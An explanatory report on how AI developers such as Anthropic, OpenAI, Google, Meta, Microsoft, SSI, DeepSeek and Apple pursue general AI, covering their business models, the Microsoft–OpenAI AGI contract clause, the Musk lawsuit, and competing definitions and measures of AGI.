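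Anthropic revised its account of this twice in about two weeks, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI helping to produce as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. It based the decision on forecasts about future models, and it hasn't published enough of them for outsiders to check.

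AI's contribution so far is disputed. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for growth in research computing.

None of this deterred investors. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and that they began trading on 19 November.

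Anthropic's mission conflicted with its sales when the Pentagon sought terms that would let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because those uses would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

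Anthropic gave up a large customer for its mission, but it has been less willing to slow down. Amodei has called for the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models, but Mowshowitz found that Anthropic would not do so alone. Its safety policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The refusal in February cost Anthropic sales without delaying its next model, whereas a pause would interrupt the loop that the company thinks it needs to survive.

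### Google's assistant and its scientific specialists

Google DeepMind can reach the billions of people who already use Google's products. Google has put Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, into Search, Gmail, its office software and Android phones. In May 2025, Hassabis set out a plan to turn Gemini into a universal assistant that understands a person's situation, makes plans and acts on any device, which he presented as a step towards AGI. People can pay for a better version of Gemini and companies can rent the models through Google Cloud, but advertising still supplied about three quarters of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2024.

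Google's plan could do the most damage to its search business. In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written answers above the ordinary results for many searches in the United States. A person who gets a full answer at the top of the page has less reason to click on an advertisement below it. Accepting that risk fits the aim of a universal assistant, but people were already taking their questions to ChatGPT, and a search company with no interest in AGI would have had to respond too.

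Google DeepMind still builds specialised systems for science, but in mathematics it has shifted towards general models. In 2024, it gave two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs needed up to three days for some of them. A year later, a version of Gemini solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, for a gold-medal score.

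General models haven't displaced AlphaFold in the same way. Protein structures are very different from what people write about in ordinary text, and drug companies will pay for good predictions. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up in 2021, develops AlphaFold's successors and designs drugs with partners such as Eli Lilly and Novartis.

Other specialised systems now contain a general model. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, Gemini models write candidate programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones go back to the models for further improvement. Google used it to speed up part of Gemini's training, which cut the total training time by 1%. This is a small example of the loop Anthropic describes, and it came from a tool for scientific and engineering problems.

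### Meta and the advertisers

Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is supposed to help each person pursue their own goals. Advertisers, who provided about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024, would pay for most of it. Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, for free inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. In April 2026, it released Muse Spark, the first of its newer Muse models, through its own app and website.

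In October 2025, Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Meta gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and later sees an advertisement for boots. It promised not to use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for advertising, and it left the European Union and Britain out of the change at first.

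The arrangement is harmless enough in the boots example, but it becomes awkward as the assistant gains more power to act. If a user asks an agent to find and buy the cheapest suitable pair, a shoe company would pay a good deal to influence the choice, while the user would want the agent to ignore the company. A subscription business has other faults, but its customer is usually also its user. Zuckerberg's two statements of the goal don't settle whose interests come first in such a case.

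Meta has also changed its mind about openness. It let people download its earlier Llama models, and Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that this cost Meta little because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. By July 2025 he was warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and Meta did not release the weights (parameters) of Muse Spark. That is hard to reconcile with his August 2026 argument for spreading power among users, because people who can use an agent only on Meta's computers have to trust Meta to keep it running and not interfere with it.

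### Microsoft's bounded systems

Suleyman's stated preference for systems limited to one domain suits Microsoft, which sells tools for particular jobs. Its customers are mostly businesses that already pay for Word, Excel, Teams and cloud computing. Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for its office software, at $30 per user per month, and sells other Copilots to programmers and doctors.

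These products depend heavily on general models from other companies. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's in September 2025. Even the medical system that Suleyman gave as his main example had a general model underneath. It was a coordinator, which made a language model act as a panel of doctors. One imaginary doctor kept a list of possible diseases, another chose tests, and another looked for reasons why the leading diagnosis might be wrong. The program got its best result with OpenAI's o3. (The human doctors it outscored had to work without colleagues or reference books.)

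A hospital might reasonably prefer a coordinator that restricts what the model is asked to do, because its designers can test that one job thoroughly. But somebody still has to build the general model, so Microsoft's safety argument for bounded systems applies only to the coordinator in its products.

The models Microsoft trains itself don't follow the preference very closely either. Under Suleyman, it has built fairly narrow systems for speech and images, but in August 2025 it also previewed MAI-1, a general-purpose language model for everyday questions. At the time, a contract with OpenAI still limited Microsoft's own work on AGI, and Suleyman didn't publish his case for domain-specific superintelligence until about ten weeks later. A company that buys such an important component from a supplier has good reason to learn to make it, whatever it thinks about generality.

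### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to sell nothing

SSI's goal and its planned product were at first the same. Sutskever said in June 2024 that the company's first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until it had built that. The founders wanted to avoid the distraction of product releases and the pressure to make money quickly. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that SSI published no research in its first two years, and that for a long time its website held little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

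In 2025, investors put $2 billion into SSI at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had neither revenue nor a product. By August 2026 it had raised a total of $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that having no product made this money go further. Larger rivals use much of their computing power to answer customers, and many of their researchers work on product features. He also thought that adding more data and chips would no longer bring fundamental advances like those of the previous decade, and that current models are much worse than people at generalising from what they have learned. If that is right, a small laboratory with a new idea has a better chance than it did a few years ago.

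By then he was less firm about the original plan. He told Patel that SSI might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time to build, or so that people could see powerful AI at work and understand it better.

An early release began to look likely in the summer of 2026. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI would get access to a new generation of Nvidia's AI hardware. In early August, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at SSI backer Andreessen Horowitz, then wrote that he had access to a model that would be the year's most important release.

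Casado didn't name the model, and 凤凰网 connected it to SSI by combining several such hints. People who own part of a company are also less likely to judge its first release impartially. On 26 August, Globes still reported only that SSI could be about to unveil something. Selling a model that falls short of superintelligence would end Sutskever's original plan, though it would fit the exceptions he gave Patel.

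### DeepSeek and open weights

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, has a similar goal and gives away its main product. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in interviews that DeepSeek aimed to build AGI and would concentrate on research, leaving applications to others. He thought that keeping a model closed would give a company only a temporary lead, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage would be a team that had learned how to innovate. He also thought that publishing its work would help it recruit.

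In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, under a licence that let anyone download, change and sell it. DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's US App Store within days, and Microsoft and Amazon soon offered R1 to their cloud customers.

Over a week in late February, DeepSeek also gave away parts of the software it used to run its models cheaply. It then estimated that renting the chips to serve its models would have cost $87,072 a day, and that charging R1's full price for every request would have brought in $562,027. It said its real income was much lower because it charged less for another model and nothing for the app.

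One would expect these choices from a laboratory that cared more about research than sales, but they also suited DeepSeek's circumstances. High-Flyer could fund the work while Liang ignored applications, and foreign companies that would hesitate to send their data to China could run an open model on their own machines. DeepSeek continued to publish its model weights in 2026 with V4.

### Apple starts from the phone

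Apple has not made building AGI a goal. The iPhone provides about half its revenue, so the company judges AI mostly by whether it makes the phone more useful. When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in 2024, it presented features such as summarising notifications, rewriting messages and removing strangers from the background of photos.

The underlying technology was more general than the list suggests. Apple put a general language model with about 3 billion parameters on the phone and trained small add-ons for particular jobs. The phone loads one add-on to summarise an email and another to proofread a reply. Larger models on Apple's servers handle harder requests, and users can choose to send some questions to ChatGPT.

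Apple's approach worked better for small features than for a broad assistant. Apple advertised a version of Siri that could use a person's messages and calendar and take actions inside apps, but postponed it in March 2025 because it wasn't ready. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini.

Apple therefore bought the hardest part from a company that had set out to build general AI. That is sensible for a company that puts applications first, since users care whether Siri can find their mother's flight number, not who trained the model. But Apple's approach works only as long as someone else pays to develop general models and agrees to sell them.

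### What the goal explains and what it doesn't

| Company | General model behind its main AI products | Main route to users | Who mostly pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Its own | ChatGPT | Businesses and subscribers |
| Anthropic | Its own | Direct sales and cloud marketplaces | Businesses |
| Google | Its own | Search, Android and other existing services | Advertisers |
| Meta | Its own | WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook | Advertisers |
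| Microsoft | OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as well as its own | Office software and the cloud | Businesses |
| SSI | Not public | None by late August 2026 | Investors |
| DeepSeek | Its own, with open weights | Free app, API and downloads | Its founder's hedge fund and API customers |
| Apple | Its own, with Google's for the next generation | iPhones and other devices | People who buy the devices |

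Companies without the goal, such as Apple, also rely on general-purpose models, so relying on one doesn't show that a company has the goal. Training one at the frontier is a better sign, though Microsoft also has commercial reasons to try that. Nearly all the companies with the goal are moving from chatbots towards agents that act for the user. This could reflect a shared idea of what general AI should do, but it could equally be a response to how much money Claude Code was making.

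Using AI to speed up AI research is more closely related to the goal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made it central to their plans, and Google has begun to do it with AlphaEvolve. A company that only wanted to sell a good assistant might use AI to write its software, as many firms do, but it would have much less reason to tell investors that its survival depends on models building their successors.

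A developer's existing customers and distribution explain who pays for its AI products. Google and Meta already sold advertising to companies that wanted to reach billions of people, and Microsoft had contracts with most large businesses. Anthropic had no comparable audience, so selling to programmers and through other companies' clouds was a practical way to grow. A developer's sources of income also largely explain whether it releases its models openly. DeepSeek and, for a time, Meta could give their models away because they had other income, while Anthropic would be giving away most of what it sells.

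SSI and DeepSeek gave up the most revenue to concentrate on research, and both had backers who could afford to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI need far more computing power than such backers have supplied, so they have to sell a great deal while pursuing general AI, and their customers influence what they build next.

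## How has the goal shaped contracts, investment and hiring?

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The two companies repeatedly rewrote these terms, usually called the AGI clause, and in April 2026 replaced them with fixed dates and a limit on payments. The goal of building AGI has been more useful for raising money and hiring researchers than for writing contracts, because investors and recruits can support it without agreeing on what AGI means.

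| Terms | Who could declare AGI | What would follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, but Microsoft has to approve the method for a new profit test | Microsoft's exclusive rights end |
| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Microsoft loses its exclusivity and its share of revenue, but keeps models and products until 2032 |
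| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Nothing changes |

### 2019: a licence for everything short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing power and that the obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI wanted the licence fees to fund its work on AGI, and that it wouldn't license anything if doing so went against its mission.

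Microsoft gave up nothing extra in the deal if AGI was decades away, and OpenAI got its money without promising to hand over the AGI it existed to build. The clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which relays reports by The Information and the *Wall Street Journal*. The article adds that "everyone laughed at" the clause back then.

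The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's Charter. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI had described a more capable system, one that would master more fields than any one person, at world-expert level, as if it combined "Curie, Turing, and Bach". Software that could do office work competently and without tiring might have met the contract's definition while falling far short of that level.

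In late 2023, VentureBeat reported that the decision about AGI belonged to the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit, three of whom were OpenAI executives. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to this but expected trouble, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the non-profit's mission. He doubted that Microsoft had simply accepted the risk, saying that this "doesn’t sound like the way Microsoft would negotiate".

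### 2023: a test of about $100 billion

When Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a second test, "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI capped its investors' total profits, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once the board determined that OpenAI's AI could generate enough profit to pay every investor the maximum. The Decoder puts Microsoft's maximum at the time at $92 billion. The Information reported a combined maximum of about $100 billion for OpenAI's earliest investors.

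Accounts of this test differ. An earlier summary by The Decoder described systems that had to generate the profits, but *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from The Information that refers to systems with "the ability to generate" them. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test of actual profits would have protected Microsoft for many years. With a test of ability, OpenAI could make its case with a forecast, though Microsoft had to approve the forecasting method.

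Microsoft gained a partial veto and probably also a threshold for "Sufficient AGI" that rose each year. GeekWire reported from the Musk trial on a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested. A footnote showed the $92 billion figure growing by 20% a year from 2025, which would bring it to about $191 billion after four increases. If the threshold followed that figure, OpenAI's models would have had to become much more valuable each year just to stay the same distance from it.

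Microsoft also accepted limits on its own research. It reportedly couldn't develop AGI itself until 2030, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, add that the agreement capped the computing power it could use to train a model. This left it unusually exposed. Satya Nadella testified that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an email in April 2022, he had worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. (IBM chose Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the better business.)

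### October 2025: the expert panel

The clause became a serious obstacle in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft wanted to delete the clause and keep its rights beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to drop the clause and wanted to reduce the 20% of its revenue that it paid Microsoft. The Decoder reports that the two companies considered replacing AGI with superintelligence, which would have raised the threshold without making it clearer.

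OpenAI and Microsoft reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early.

An AGI declaration could once have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology, but now it would mainly cost Microsoft money. If the panel agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 in any case. But it would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

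Microsoft received about 27% of the restructured OpenAI, a stake then worth about $135 billion, with no limit on its returns. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, OpenAI was able to restructure and gained more freedom to work with other companies, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

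The same agreement ended the ban on Microsoft's own AGI work. It kept some limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property, but these were well above what the leading models of the day used. Nine days later, Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team.

Neither company named the panel's members or published its criteria. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that Altman and Nadella didn't share a definition or a timeline when they appeared together on a podcast.

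### 2026: from a declaration to a date

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round of $110 billion, including up to $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud competitor. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as does the process for deciding whether OpenAI has reached it. In the arrangement, which lasted exactly two months, Microsoft publicly accepted the Amazon partnership, and OpenAI publicly confirmed that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its share of revenue.

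Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, it will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but no longer exclusively. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force, and so did Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The full contract isn't public, but nothing in the published terms still depends on AGI.

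OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud company. In *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, Siegler thought this was the whole reason for the change, since selling through several clouds had helped Anthropic catch up. Microsoft stopped sharing its revenue from OpenAI's models with OpenAI, and no longer had to worry about a declaration that AGI had been reached.

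Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38b* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the limit is $38 billion. For a fast-growing company, such a limit works somewhat like the old clause. Suppose OpenAI's revenue is $40 billion in the first year that counts, $80 billion in the second and $120 billion in the third. At 20%, it would pay $8 billion, then $16 billion, and reach the limit about seven months into the third year, when payments would stop regardless of what its models can do.

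### Why AGI made a poor contract term

The best trigger for a payment is an event that both sides can observe and neither controls. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary written before the April change, compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass disaster risk to investors. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Newer bonds use triggers such as wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, some buyers of experimental drugs promise the seller more money if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

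AGI has no independent measure, and OpenAI had reason to interpret the term more generously than Microsoft did. If the October 2025 terms had still applied when OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $40 billion, a ruling that it had built AGI would have saved it about $8 billion a year at Microsoft's expense. The two chief executives' opinions matched their companies' interests. Altman called AGI a "near-term thing", while Nadella said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. Both may have been sincere, but a contract shouldn't depend on the parties' sincerity.

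The panel would have dealt with the conflict of interest, but the definition would still have been vague. Its members would have had to decide what counts as outperforming people at most valuable work, and whether they could judge that before employers had used the system. If hospitals had been slow to adopt it for legal reasons, for example, the experts would have had little evidence of how well it did a doctor's job.

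The profit test set a specific threshold, $100 billion, but it didn't measure AGI. A system might be able to earn that much by targeting advertisements superbly while being useless at everything else, and a system that could do every job would fail the test if competition forced its owner to sell it at cost.

OpenAI and Microsoft solved the problem by no longer making Microsoft's licence depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. This lets OpenAI use the term more freely. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, his words had no effect on the licence. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether they did.

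### Amazon's hidden milestone

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also contain an AGI condition. Two days before the deal, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock listing. The parties were still negotiating.

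Amazon (2026) confirmed the split in its filing with the US securities regulator and stated that the commitment to the larger sum ends if Amazon hasn't invested it by 31 December 2028. GeekWire found two events in the filing that would force Amazon to pay before it chose to. One is a stock listing, as The Information had reported. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition Amazon blacked out.

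The public evidence doesn't settle whether the hidden event is AGI. GeekWire inferred that it isn't, because Altman had told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But his remark doesn't rule out a funding milestone tied to AGI, since reaching that milestone would start a payment, not stop a deal. The event could also be something more ordinary, such as a revenue target.

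The AGI condition may never matter, because Amazon also has to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI lists in time. Amazon can wait to buy them until five business days after OpenAI publishes its prospectus. OpenAI had already disclosed a confidential filing by June 2026.

### What Musk v. OpenAI decided about the mission

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a legal ruling on whether OpenAI had kept its original goal. He had put about $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its non-profit mission. According to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the non-profit $150 billion, and both men to be removed from their posts.

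AGI is part of OpenAI's mission, but The Information reported that it "eluded direct discussion" during the three-week trial in Oakland, California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that this wasn't a technical case and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail. She wanted to know whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning its legal duty to use donations for their promised purpose.

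The jury in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI did not decide whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). They stopped at the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026), so they didn't consider whether Microsoft had helped with a breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

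So the verdict isn't evidence of whether OpenAI kept to its mission, but some of the testimony is more useful. Nadella praised the partnership for creating "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that he didn't know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced. That fits poorly with the idea that the nonprofit independently guards the mission, though its board did briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

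### How promises raise money

The sociology of expectations studies what happens when people make promises about a technology before anyone can know whether they will come true. Harro van Lente, Arie Rip and others have described a typical sequence. Somebody promises a technology, and investors, researchers and governments commit resources because they find the promise credible or fear missing out. The promise then becomes a requirement. Those who made it have to show progress, and competitors feel they have to make the same promise.

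A promise can attract money and still be sincere, or even correct. Moore's law is an example. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers began planning around this, partly because each expected its rivals to keep up, and their planning helped the prediction stay true for decades.

Altman told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that he expected "to raise a lot more over time" because there was "a lot of compute to build out between here and AGI", according to VentureBeat. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) puts OpenAI's long-term obligations at more than $1.4 trillion, or 35 years of revenue at the rate the company had reached by August 2026. Its suppliers would be unlikely to sign such contracts unless they expected OpenAI to become one of the largest companies in the world.

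Those suppliers now depend on the same expectation, and many other companies' plans would no longer make sense if OpenAI announced that a good coding agent was enough. Foley reports that 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company had already included the OpenAI partnership in its projections when it announced $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Amazon is investing up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI has agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

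Still, the promise of AGI isn't the only possible reason for the spending. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and a cloud company can justify a data centre if it expects customers to want far more of the AI they already use. In a study of OpenAI's business for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the journalist Merchant describes the company as a product of Silicon Valley mythology and a decade of near-zero interest rates. Low rates may help explain how OpenAI got started, but they don't explain its later and largest funding rounds, which came after rates rose sharply in 2022.

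Companies also use the promise to recruit. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists attracting and retaining talent for the mission among the purposes of its 2025 restructuring. In June 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. Microsoft's superintelligence team included researchers hired away from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Goldman and Kahn called the "superintelligence" label "better marketing than science", and it was probably meant partly to attract recruits, since the companies were competing for the same few people. But the label can't have been enough by itself, because Meta also had to offer extraordinary amounts of money.

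People who join a company because of this goal can also hold it to its promise, and they are more likely to resign over it than people hired to write ordinary software. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI earlier and started a competitor.

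Companies are more careful when they write for investors, but they still promote AGI's potential. OpenAI used to advise investors to think of their money as something like a donation, because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. That warning also served as a sales pitch. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus makes a more conventional pitch, citing the $40 trillion worth of knowledge work done around the world each year. US law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but not over forecasts made in initial public offerings. Claims in a prospectus are therefore better evidence of what a company is prepared to defend than remarks at a product launch, even though its lawyers will have added warnings.

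### Do costly actions show belief?

People who think the companies are sincere about pursuing AGI can point out that some have given up money to do it. OpenAI dropped Sora, and Safe Superintelligence went two years without selling anything. A company that only wanted the prestige of the goal could have talked about AGI while selling whatever it could.

The argument that the goal shaped a decision is good when a company that doubted the goal would have acted differently. That is hard to show for Sora, which was failing commercially. OpenAI's 2019 decision to license technology rather than build a product looks more like a sacrifice, but the company launched its GPT-3 API only eleven months later. Safe Superintelligence gave up more, although its investors bore most of the cost.

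The AGI clause is harder to interpret. OpenAI's defense of the clause in 2025, when the company badly needed Microsoft's approval, suggests that OpenAI valued it. But the clause would have been useful in negotiations even if nobody at OpenAI expected AGI soon. Microsoft's efforts to remove it don't show that Microsoft expected AGI either, since a false declaration of AGI could have been as expensive as a true one.

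OpenAI then gave up the clause two months after Altman had said AGI was near. The clause could have let OpenAI end its payments to Microsoft early, so giving it up is some evidence that Altman was not confident an expert panel would soon agree with him. The evidence is weak because the reported $38 billion limit reduced what OpenAI stood to lose, and the new terms gave it immediate access to Amazon's customers. A company preparing for a stock listing might also reasonably prefer a limit it can show investors to a claim it would have to prove to a panel.

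## Can "as capable as humans across all tasks" be defined and measured?

Researchers can measure whether an AI system is as capable as people, but first they have to choose which people, which tasks, which tools and how to add up the results. Several groups have made these choices differently. The differences can change which of two systems ranks as more general, and they help explain why AGI was a poor contract term for Microsoft and OpenAI.

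### Jobs as the test

In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an "employment test". A system passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress towards human-level AI is then measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

The test uses work that employers already know how to judge, but the fraction can mislead. A system that could do only nine-tenths of every job would score zero, however much labour it saved. A thousand specialised machines, each doing one job, could also reach a high score without any of them being general. Nilsson argued instead for reaching the same result by building general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn jobs as people do.

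### An equation for intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, published a definition in 2007 that doesn't mention people at all. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment μ sends the agent observations and rewards, much as a video game sends pictures and points. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The result, Υ, is the agent's "universal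 intelligence".

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. Every extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment halves its weight, so simple environments count the most and very complicated ones count for almost nothing.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an exact score for a chatbot or a person. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) raises the deeper objection that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine. The right choice of machine can make any agent look optimal. Hutter himself published a proof of this kind with Jan Leike in 2015.

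The choice of reference machine can change which agent scores higher, even with only two environments. Suppose the shortest program for a guessing game is 3 bits long and the shortest for a maze is 6 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. One agent earns 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze, for a weighted score of about 0.114. Another earns 0.5 and 1.0, for about 0.078. If a different reference machine makes the maze the 3-bit program and the game the 6-bit one, the first agent scores about 0.027 and the second about 0.133 with the same results in each environment.

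### Learning instead of knowing

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills in 2019. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he objected to the usual tests because enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason.

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. They would score the same on an ordinary test, but by Chollet's standard the first is far more intelligent. Under his measure, a system scores higher when the test situations differ more from its practice, and lower when it had more practice or more relevant knowledge built in. An AGI would be a system that learns new skills at least as efficiently as a person.

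Chollet also published a set of puzzles to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. He designed the puzzles to need only basic knowledge that people share, such as counting and recognising objects.

The hard part of measuring learning efficiency is accounting for what a system knew beforehand. A language model has read more than any person could, while a person inherits a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. Bennett notes that Chollet's formal measure, like Legg and Hutter's, uses Kolmogorov complexity. A hospital choosing a system to read X-rays will care how often it is right, even if it needed ten million X-rays to learn.

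### Google DeepMind's grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates performance from generality. The calculator and the early chatbots illustrate this distinction. The paper's grid has six levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general. The version below uses a later revision of the labels.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
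| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None yet |
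| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

To reach a level in the general column, a system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed. The ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but Morris and colleagues don't require it. They count what a system could do, even if no one has deployed it, because laws and social habits can prevent a capable system from being deployed.

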